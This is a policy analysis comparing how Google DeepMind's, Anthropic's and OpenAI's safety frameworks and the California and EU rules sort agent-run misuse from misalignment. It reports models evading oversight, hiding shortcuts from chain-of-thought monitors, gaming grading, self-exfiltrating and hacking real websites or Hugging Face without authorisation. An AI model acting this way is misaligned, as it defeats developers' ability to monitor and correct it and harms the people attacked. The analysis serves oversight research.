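In version 1 of the framework, from May 2024, all the thresholds concerned people misusing models or getting help from them. This included the thresholds for self-replication and AI research, the two abilities that now seem most closely connected with runaway AI. Google DeepMind treated self-replication as a form of misuse under the heading "Autonomy", and it described the danger of AI research as the risk that malicious people would use one powerful model to build others. It later moved AI research to the misalignment side of the framework and removed self-replication from the thresholds.

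| Version | Misuse | AI research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Autonomy, biological attacks, cyberattacks | A kind of misuse | Left for future work |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Autonomy removed | Still a kind of misuse | "Deceptive alignment" |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation | A part of its own | Exploratory levels, with no rules attached |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation | Joined with misalignment | A Tracked level, with rules attached |

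The autonomy level had addressed what a criminal could do with a self-sustaining model. Version 2 replaced it with levels for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while it pursues others, and so could act against them. Google DeepMind (2025) then had separate thresholds for people who misuse a model and for a model that deceives people. Flynn and colleagues describe the new thresholds as warning levels for when a model "starts to think deceptively".

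Google DeepMind's change log in version 3.1 gives only a date for version 2 and doesn't explain why autonomy was removed. One possible reason is that self-replication does no harm by itself. The copies have to do something harmful, such as attacking computers or manipulating people, and the company has thresholds for both. OpenAI's framework similarly excludes from its replication category anything that a Tracked Category already covers.

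Version 3 added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests of manipulation, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Large-scale fraud might qualify under this level, so it has a better chance of being covered at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI. But Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and does not specify the "high stakes contexts" it applies to.

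Version 3 also covered models that might stop their operators from directing, modifying or shutting them down. Google DeepMind set two levels of "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal. A model at Level 1 could evade basic oversight, and a model at Level 2 could do so even while people monitored its written reasoning. Both levels were "illustrative only", so reaching them triggered no obligations.

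In version 3.1, Google DeepMind kept the wording of Level 1 almost unchanged but made it a Tracked level and set conditions for releasing a model that reaches it. It also dropped Level 2. The framework now addresses severe misalignment only through the two Critical levels for AI research, so a model that was extremely good at hiding its actions but could not do useful AI research would never reach a Critical level for misalignment.

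Version 3.1 covers self-replication only indirectly. Google DeepMind lists "agency" among the general abilities that its staff must consider in any risk assessment, and it mentions that good security also stops a model from exfiltrating itself. A model that earned money, rented servers and ran copies of itself on them would have met the old autonomy level, but it would not reach any level in version 3.1 on that basis alone. The cyber level might apply if a criminal used the copies for high-impact hacking, and the stealth level might apply if the copies evaded Google's own oversight.

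That arrangement covers most ways replication could cause a catastrophe. But the later thresholds do not directly address the company's 2024 worry about harmful operations that fund their own growth. Google DeepMind's staff can still include such operations in their estimates of severe harm if they think of them, but no threshold prompts them to test for this.

### The argument for sorting by intent

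In their 2025 paper on technical safety, Shah and colleagues explain why Google DeepMind separates human attackers from misaligned models. They want to group dangers that developers can address with similar measures. A heading such as "cyber offence" does not do this, because it identifies the kind of damage but not whom or what the developer must stop.

Two AI agents could carry out identical break-ins at a hospital for different reasons. One might be following a customer's instructions to steal patient records. The other might be doing legitimate work for a customer and break in unprompted to get data that would help it finish. The logs of the two attacks might look the same. In the first case, the AI company can close the customer's account, and it might have prevented the theft by checking who the customer was. Neither step helps in the second case, because the customer did nothing wrong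 and the same model might break in somewhere else the next day while working for another innocent customer.

Shah and colleagues also propose different ways to test the defences against misuse and misalignment. For misuse, staff try to misuse the model. If testers who know all the safeguards in detail can't get it to do dangerous work, outsiders probably can't either, although a determined attacker may put in more effort. This works because people can play the part of a human attacker. Playing a misaligned model is harder, because testers don't know what it would want or notice. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the model is hostile and ask whether the company's defences would hold.

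On this view, an agent-run campaign is misuse no matter how little the person does after setting the goal, because the person still has the bad intent and intervening with them is usually easiest. Sorting by autonomy instead would group a criminal's obedient agent with a disobedient coding agent, although better obedience would fix only the coding agent. I find it hard to think of a better rule for choosing safeguards than sorting by intent.

 

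Shah and colleagues claim less for their scheme than the framework does. They identify four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, honest mistakes by AI systems, and "structural risks". Structural risks arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering should prevent most of them, and structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions. They stress that the areas overlap, do not cover every risk, and are "not a categorization".

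The framework turns two of these overlapping areas into separate parts with separate obligations, a step that needs its own justification. Hostile people and hostile models call for different tools, but that does not by itself justify guarding against one of them only outside the company, or responding to smaller harms from one and not the other.

### What depends on the label

When a model reaches a misuse level, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards, such as refusals and account monitoring, only for external deployment. When a model reaches a level in the other part of the framework, the company also requires safeguards for "high-risk internal deployments", in which staff use the model for work that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research.

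Version 3 had applied this rule to "large scale" internal deployments. Purpose is a better criterion than size, since a few agents that control Google's security systems could do more damage than thousands that summarise meetings. But neither part requires deployment safeguards during "further development". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a research evaluation, and a similar escape at Google might happen before these requirements applied.

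At OpenAI, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment when staff use the model widely, whereas Google DeepMind's cyber level triggers only safeguards against misuse. To trigger Google DeepMind's internal safeguards, the model must also reach the stealth level or one of the AI research levels. A model skilled at hacking would probably be stealthy too, but staff would have to test for that separately.

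The biggest difference for agent-run misuse is in the Tracked levels. Google DeepMind has them for CBRN and misalignment but not for cyber, so no level covers cyber harm that is significant but not severe. If agents broke into several hundred small firms and extorted a modest sum from each, the owners would suffer badly and the total harm might well be significant, yet the model that made it possible could remain below the only cyber threshold.

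Version 1 had a threshold for almost exactly this, "Cyber autonomy level 1", which a model reached if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2024 that people with limited skills could already carry out such attacks, but reasoned that automation would make them much cheaper and allow them at scale. By version 3, the company had only one cyber level, for high-impact attacks. Flynn and colleagues say the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment.

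That is a fair reason for removing lesser attacks from the Critical levels, but it doesn't explain why they were still left out when version 3.1 created a tier for lesser harms. Google DeepMind says it may add Tracked levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops, and its ordinary safety practices apply to every model, including those that reach no level. It also has an alert threshold just below the Critical cyber level, but that threshold is meant to warn of severe harm and doesn't set how much lesser harm is acceptable.

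When Google DeepMind judges its safeguards against misuse, it can take a rival's weaker protections into account. This makes some sense, because attackers could use the rival's model instead. The company does not list this factor for safeguards against misalignment, presumably because a rival's weaker protections don't make Google's own model more trustworthy.

Google DeepMind's misuse safeguards apply only to external deployment, so they don't cover its own staff. The company says it monitors the risk of insider misuse but considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now. Version 1 went further on paper, since one of its stronger sets of safeguards included some protection against inappropriate internal access, such as automated monitoring of large-scale internal use.

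Google DeepMind is stricter about employees who might steal a model. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, lists a new security standard, Level 2+, as one of the update's two main changes. Level 2+ builds on a standard from the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, for example through dedicated insider-risk teams. An employee who tries to copy the weights therefore faces more obstacles than one who is allowed to use the model and sets it to work on a crime.

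Monitoring for misaligned behaviour might still catch that employee's agents. Google DeepMind's safeguards for AI research and misalignment can include measures against large-scale misuse. But they cover the employee's work only if the model has reached a level in that part of the framework and the task counts as high-risk.

### The stealth and situational awareness level

The Tracked level for misalignment combines situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the model's working environment, with stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. For example, an agent might notice that a monitor reads its final report but not the files it edits along the way, and then make unauthorised changes to those files.

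A model reaches the level when its reasoning gives it enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then assesses the risk periodically, considering the model's tendencies as well as its abilities and the defences around it. If using the model internally looks too risky, staff add safeguards, such as monitoring its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts).

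Google DeepMind can accept the remaining risk either by showing that its safeguards are good enough or by concluding that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That conclusion relies on evidence about how the model behaves. Stein-Perlman doubted that such evidence could prove OpenAI's models aligned, and it is even weaker here because this level is for models that may be able to hide things.

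Monitoring the chain of thought has a related weakness. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Shah and colleagues had warned of this problem in 2025, when they advised against training a model on its monitor's verdicts. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, for the same reason.

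The result makes the loss of version 3's Level 2 more important. Level 2 described a model that could undermine human control even while people monitored its reasoning, and the company was still researching a remedy. Under version 3.1, a model that passed that point would be at the same Tracked level as one that a simple monitor could catch. Staff could respond with stronger safeguards, but the framework has no higher threshold that would require a safety case for misalignment alone.

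The level is of limited use for agent-run misuse because it concerns human control over the model. A criminal's agent may be very stealthy towards its victims while fully obeying the criminal. The same skills could help it evade Google's monitors. A stealth test would then be informative about both dangers, but Google DeepMind does not use the result to decide what safeguards against misuse a model needs.

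### The levels that Gemini models have reached

Google's Gemini models came closest to a Critical level in cybersecurity. According to the AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, Google DeepMind found Gemini 2.5 Pro below its thresholds for uplift, autonomy and both levels of instrumental reasoning. The autonomy test was RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, so the result has little to do with self-replication.

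Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold for cyber. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking, but according to the model card that ConductAtlas quotes, it still did not provide enough uplift to reach the Critical level. Google DeepMind said it would continue to apply safeguards in this domain.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon more cautiously. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company gave the model first to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The restricted release shows that Google took the model's hacking ability seriously, but it does not establish that the model had reached the Critical level.

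Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the framework's division, with one assessment of misuse and another of "loss of control". It tests the model against both Critical and Tracked levels for CBRN, but only against a Critical level for cyber. The two kinds of risk still overlap in places. For example, the CBRN assessment covers whether the model recognised it was being tested and deliberately did badly, because a misaligned model could make itself look less useful to attackers than it is.

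Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in its loss-of-control assessment. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Under the framework's definitions, this puts Argon below both Critical levels for AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Dragan and Popa add that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

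The finding on AI research may not hold for long. In an interview reported by The News International in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and Google DeepMind can assess this using both evidence about its own rate of progress and tests of the model.

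## Anthropic's short list of threats and the absence of a cyberattack threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned models and one for automated research. Unlike OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, it has none for cyberattacks. Anthropic spent much of 2026 restricting models because they were so good at hacking, but it did this outside the policy. Its protection against agent-run attacks therefore depends mostly on other rules and its own discretion.

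### The four thresholds of version 3.4

The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic still listed it as the latest when it updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

| Threshold | What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain its current classifiers, vetted access, jailbreak testing and security for the weights |
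| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with effects at least comparable to COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, in a place where people rely on the model and give it sensitive access | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
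| Automated research and development | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly help double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment, and pursue ambitious security research |

Only the two weapons thresholds deal specifically with misuse, and neither covers a criminal who uses Claude for extortion, fraud or sabotage of a power grid. They are also narrower than they were in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which covered radiological and nuclear weapons too.

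Anthropic's research on safeguards has had a similar focus. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of its past safety goals, includes a goal to match the combined ability of all outside participants in its bug bounty to find jailbreaks. Anthropic reported reaching this goal in October 2026, after a comparison that used its biological weapons classifiers.

Anthropic also commits to less at each threshold than it once did. Under version 2.2, it promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

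Another reason for the change was that the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. The company had added the safeguards as a precaution, but found this evidence too weak to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

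### From a replication threshold to a checkpoint

In the 2023 policy, autonomous replication and adaptation was a threshold that automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced it with a "checkpoint". A model that reached the checkpoint would undergo further tests. Anthropic would speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards but would not have to apply them yet.

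Anthropic explains in the changelog that it had chosen replication in an attempt to have some threshold while it developed a better sense of the threats. It had since concluded that replication "at the levels we initially considered" did not require AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its next set of safeguards. That wording leaves open whether a greater ability to replicate would require ASL-3. Anthropic did not set a higher threshold for replication, but it added one for AI research in the same update.

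By version 2.2, the checkpoint had become a test of general engineering skill, which a model reached if it could complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic regarded this as a step towards automated AI research and other abilities "that may warrant similar attention", such as autonomous replication. The company aimed to have the ASL-3 security standard in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint, and would then begin testing for the full research threshold and any additional risks.

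Version 3 has neither the checkpoint nor a replication threshold. Anthropic now addresses replication mainly in its Risk Reports, which it must now publish every three to six months. The February 2026 *Risk Report* lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among eight pathways through which sabotage by a model could lead to catastrophe.

This makes replication a matter of misalignment. OpenAI's definition, by contrast, includes a model that replicates because someone told it to, and Google DeepMind originally classed the whole danger as misuse. Anthropic describes its threat model as one of AI "autonomously causing harm", which fits a model that escapes on its own initiative but doesn't obviously cover a fraudster who orders an agent to spread across rented servers and pay for them with stolen money.

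### How cyber operations left the policy

Version 2.2 also had no cyber threshold, but Anthropic kept a list of abilities that needed "significant investigation" and might require stronger safeguards, and "Cyber Operations" was the only entry. Anthropic defined this as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. This definition would cover both attacks run by agents and attacks in which a model only advises.

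Anthropic gave two reasons for not setting a cyberattack threshold. It did not yet know where to set one or which safeguards it should require, and defenders could use the same abilities, so stronger safeguards might be unnecessary. In the meantime, it promised to consult experts, test its models, and consider releasing the most capable ones in stages or to selected users. It hoped to decide on thresholds in a later version. The changelog lists no changes to this approach in versions 2.1 or 2.2.

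Anthropic also left out persuasion, which it did not think it understood well enough to include.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the watch list without adding a cyber threshold. Anthropic does not explain why in its post on the rewrite. Two months later, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to selected defenders. Version 2.2 had included an instruction to consider this kind of restricted access, but by then the policy no longer mentioned it.

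Omitting cyberattacks has practical effects even though the thresholds in version 3 are weaker. For each listed threat, Anthropic must publicly assess the remaining risk, describe its safeguards and say whether a model has crossed the threshold. It does not have to do this for cyber misuse. A Risk Report must cover an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally only if the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. A model that is only more useful to hackers does not have to be covered.

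### The case for a narrow policy

Anthropic reserves the policy for catastrophic risk, its term for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives no figures and deliberately avoids statutory definitions, which it addresses in a separate framework for legal compliance. On a natural reading, this is a higher bar than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Most agent-run crime would fall far short of either definition. A simultaneous attack on several countries' power grids and banks might meet both, so Anthropic's definition doesn't by itself exclude all cyberattacks.

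Anthropic's main argument for a short list, made in the February report, is that concentrating on a few risks is more likely to produce robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. Anthropic adds that these safeguards often partly generalise. Classifiers are a plausible example, since a company that has learned to block requests about pathogens can adapt the method to requests about hacking.

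When choosing which threats to prioritise, Anthropic considers:

- how much damage a threat could do, and how likely that damage is;
- whether AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies and background conditions;
- whether history makes the scenario believable; and
- other factors, such as how hard it would be to notice early signs and respond in time.

Cyberattacks probably fit the last two criteria poorly. Decades of hacking have not caused harm comparable to a pandemic, and a rise in agent-run attacks should produce many smaller incidents before a catastrophic one, whereas a new pathogen might give no warning. However, Anthropic makes an exception when there are specific reasons to expect AI to break the historical pattern. Its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public suggests that it soon saw such reasons in the case of hacking.

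In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August 2026 edition, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "odd, even now" to leave cyber out. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. His objection applies more strongly to the current policy than it would have in 2025, when Anthropic was at least committed to working out a threshold.

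### Who directs a model towards sabotage

The misalignment threshold could be read to include some forms of misuse. It covers systems that could plausibly commit sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", and the person deliberately directing the system could be a criminal giving orders to an agent.

More likely, deliberate direction has the narrower meaning of building a hidden aim into a model, for instance by poisoning its training data. In its recommendations on automated research, Anthropic uses the same pair of adverbs for models that developers have "deliberately or inadvertently trained with dangerous goals". Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also supports this reading, because it separately argues that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low.

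The threshold's title has also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) called it "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", which described the model's position but not its motives. If an official in a finance ministry ordered its agent to corrupt the ministry's forecasts, the case would fit the old title fairly well, but it would be awkward to call the agent misaligned when it is doing what its user asked. Under either title, the threshold covers only models that have sensitive access and that people rely on heavily, which excludes a criminal's agent attacking a company from outside.

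The August report complicates matters by defining misalignment very broadly. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model's computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a fully informed, reasonable person would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave). An agent that knowingly steals medical records for a customer would meet this definition, even though it is doing what the customer asked.

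But Anthropic's risk estimate counts such harm only if it contributes to catastrophe. Anthropic examines these contributions through the eight pathways, which include tampering with safety research, poisoning the training of later models and undermining decisions in major governments. The theft of the records would therefore be misaligned behaviour but would add nothing to the rating.

### One safety case for users, insiders and models

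Anthropic comes closest to treating misuse and misalignment together in its threshold for automated research. According to the February report, this research could upset the balance of power within or between countries if people stay in control of it, and AI systems with dangerous goals of their own could start a catastrophe themselves.

Anthropic therefore recommends that a developer whose model reaches this threshold make a strong argument about three groups:

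- **Users:** no user or team, even with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing its weights.
- **Insiders:** the model does not significantly help malicious employees, including those with the most access, to cause such harm. The controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive.
- **Models:** nobody has trained the model with dangerous goals, on purpose or by accident, or it is otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophe autonomously.

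The argument about users covers more than chemical and biological weapons, so a developer would also have to consider a catastrophic cyberattack, whether the attacker or the agent took most of the steps. The argument about insiders covers employees, whom Google DeepMind's misuse safeguards leave out. Someone who followed this recommendation would not have to decide first whether an agent's attack was misuse or misalignment, because either would count against the model.

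However, the three-part case is a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic would have to make such an argument itself if it had, or would soon have, a model past this threshold and also had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. It also promises to match its competitors if all those with comparable models can make strong safety arguments. Neither commitment would apply if a close competitor could not make such an argument.

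Some of Anthropic's plans address human and AI threats together. The company intends to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". This could catch an employee's rogue project but would not cover a customer's campaign.

The combined approach is recent. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found that in its first two years the policy had taken effect mainly for high-stakes human misuse. The report was practice for future commitments on dangers that begin with the model's own behaviour. Under version 2.2, a model that could automate an entry-level researcher's job required stronger security and a case about misaligned goals, but no new safeguards against misuse by customers.

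### Hacking in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The 186-page report assesses the four threats in the policy and has no chapter or rating for cyber. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, calls offensive cyber the biggest driver of change in it.

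The clearest example is the rating for misalignment, which Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, the main reason was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5, running without its normal safeguards, took harmful actions against real targets on the internet. Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating as a precaution.

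Hacking thus affects the policy's ratings when a model does it without authorisation. If a customer had ordered the same attack, it would have been misuse, and no chapter of the report would have had to assess it. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) had urged policymakers in April to consider what a capable model does when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits, as well as what a criminal might ask of it. That is a good reason to study hacking as a form of misalignment, but not a reason to stop studying it as a form of misuse.

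The report also shows what difference it makes for a threat to be on the list. Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who gave feedback on its models worked without the classifiers that block biological weapons requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of exchanges at 133 million. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the surviving transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

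The policy requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its previous Risk Report. If its cyber classifiers were not among those safeguards, a similar failure in them might never have become public.

Anthropic was less sure of itself on automated research than before. It disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February edition's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

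On misalignment, Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating, mainly because so much remains uncertain. He thinks Anthropic is probably right that its models are not yet very good at acting covertly, but expects them to get better at it. He does not accept that ruling out the eight pathways rules out everything else, and he is unconvinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from exfiltrating itself. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. Claude models had hacked real websites during the company's own tests, and Anthropic found out only when OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to review its records.

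The policy lets Anthropic base its case against sabotage on what its models cannot yet do. Anthropic writes that this case "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations", and that developers will need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. That evidence includes monitoring, which the company will need to rely on more as its models become more capable.

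### Rules and restrictions outside the policy

Anthropic leaves other forms of misuse to its usage policy, which binds everyone who uses its products. The policy prohibits fraud, incitement to violence and the spread of misinformation, among other things, and Anthropic enforces it with automated detection. It applies however small the harm, and whether the user or an agent carries out the steps. But the policy governs only the use of Anthropic's products, and doesn't set a level of hacking ability at which the company should hold back a model.

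Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates people who break the company's rules. The *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud. This report is where Anthropic describes the campaigns in which agents did much of the work. The company cuts off the activity, strengthens its safeguards, and shares what it learns with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

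The team can act only when it detects a campaign, which may be hard if each request looks innocent. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can connect requests over time. The company says it has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests. Agent-run campaigns would be particularly hard to detect if Anthropic could not store records, though customers who had arranged for it to keep no data may object to the change.

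Anthropic relies on limiting access to its strongest models. It kept Mythos-class models from general release until it had built stronger safeguards for a public version, Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader classifiers. Mythos 5 remained available by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. The public version's safety therefore depends heavily on the classifiers, since anyone who got past them would be using essentially the same model.

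Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) describes a wider system with three levels of access for vetted security professionals. Models on general release block most cyber work, including some harmless programming that classifiers mistake for an attack. Approved users get the most capable models with fewer blocks. OpenAI uses a similar trusted access system for its own cyber models.

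The restrictions may be working. Only one misuse case in the September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another. The evidence is limited, because the report contains only notable cases that Anthropic detected and those models had been available for a shorter time than the others. ai.rud.is argues that equally capable models, such as the Chinese GLM 5.3, are already available without such restrictions. If so, attackers who cannot use Mythos could use those models instead.

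Mowshowitz takes safety policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects a leading company to treat an obviously dangerous model with care even if it has crossed no threshold, and to find a way around a threshold that seems to block a harmless model. Anthropic's handling of Mythos supports the first part of this prediction. Mowshowitz still wants companies to honour their thresholds, because otherwise they can rationalise breaking a commitment when they are in a hurry to release something.

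In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model so that it could strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic had made clear in version 3.1 of its policy that it might pause even when not required to. But because the policy has no cyber threshold, it gives outsiders no standard for judging whether Anthropic should be satisfied in January.

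## How California and EU rules draw the line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers them. Anthropic wrote the second document to comply with a California law, in effect since 1 January 2026, that requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The company kept the older policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. OpenAI published its own compliance document, which also covers an EU code, on 28 May 2026.

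The California and EU rules don't use the same categories as the voluntary frameworks. Under California's rules, a cyberattack or fraud counts as a catastrophic risk only if no person meaningfully supervised the model, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

### Catastrophic risk in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to great harm. Either more than 50 people must be killed or seriously injured, or property losses must exceed $1 billion. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

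- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition covers fraud because it counts "theft by false pretense" as theft. None of the three voluntary frameworks has a separate threshold for fraud. California's figures are also far lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A fraud that took slightly more than $10,000 from each of 100,000 people would exceed California's limit.

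However, those losses would have to count as a single incident, and SB 53 does not define "incident". The state might argue that one plan run by one group of agents is one incident, while a developer might count 100,000 separate thefts. Agent-run campaigns often cause harm by repeating a small crime many times, so how incidents are counted could matter as much as the wording on supervision.

SB 53 excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form and from lawful activity by the federal government. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) adds that a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property. If an attack on a bank reduced its market value by $5 billion but cost it only $100 million in stolen money and repairs, the counted loss would be well below the limit.

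California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a model trained with fewer is exempt however good it is at hacking. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework.

### A test of supervision

SB 53's clause on cyberattacks and serious crimes does not mention intent. Google DeepMind would class an agent's break-in at a hospital as misuse if a criminal ordered it and as misalignment if the agent did it unprompted. The SB 53 clause covers both cases if nobody meaningfully supervised the break-in and the damage was large enough. If the criminal had closely supervised the agent, the clause would not cover the attack, even with the same intent and damage.

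The clause therefore groups agent-run misuse with runaway agents and leaves out assisted misuse. For weapons, however, California does count assistance. A model that advises a terrorist on making a pathogen meets the definition even if the terrorist carries out every step, but a model that coaches hackers through a $5 billion attack does not, because people ran the attack.

The supervision condition applies to cyberattacks as well as to the other crimes. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* both read it this way. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, however, lists carrying out a cyberattack as a dangerous capability in its own right and mentions no supervision condition. It appears to summarize an earlier version of the bill, because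 it also describes a power for the attorney general to redefine which developers are large, which legislators removed in late amendments. If that summary is accurate, legislators also narrowed the bill's treatment of cyberattacks.

The legislature was aware of the distinction between misuse and misalignment but did not include it in the definition. In its findings, it said it passed the law partly because of concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

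### The EU's four risks

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Providers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for managing risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), they must use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

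According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples.

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent that obeys a criminal doesn't fit this description, because the criminal can still redirect it or shut it down. An agent-run hacking campaign therefore belongs under cyber offence, whether or not the hacker supervises it as it runs.

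Fraud is harder to place. A scam manipulates its victims, but the term "harmful manipulation" mainly suggests propaganda and election interference. A provider could identify mass fraud as an additional systemic risk, but it is not one of the four that every provider must assess.

### How the companies adopted the categories

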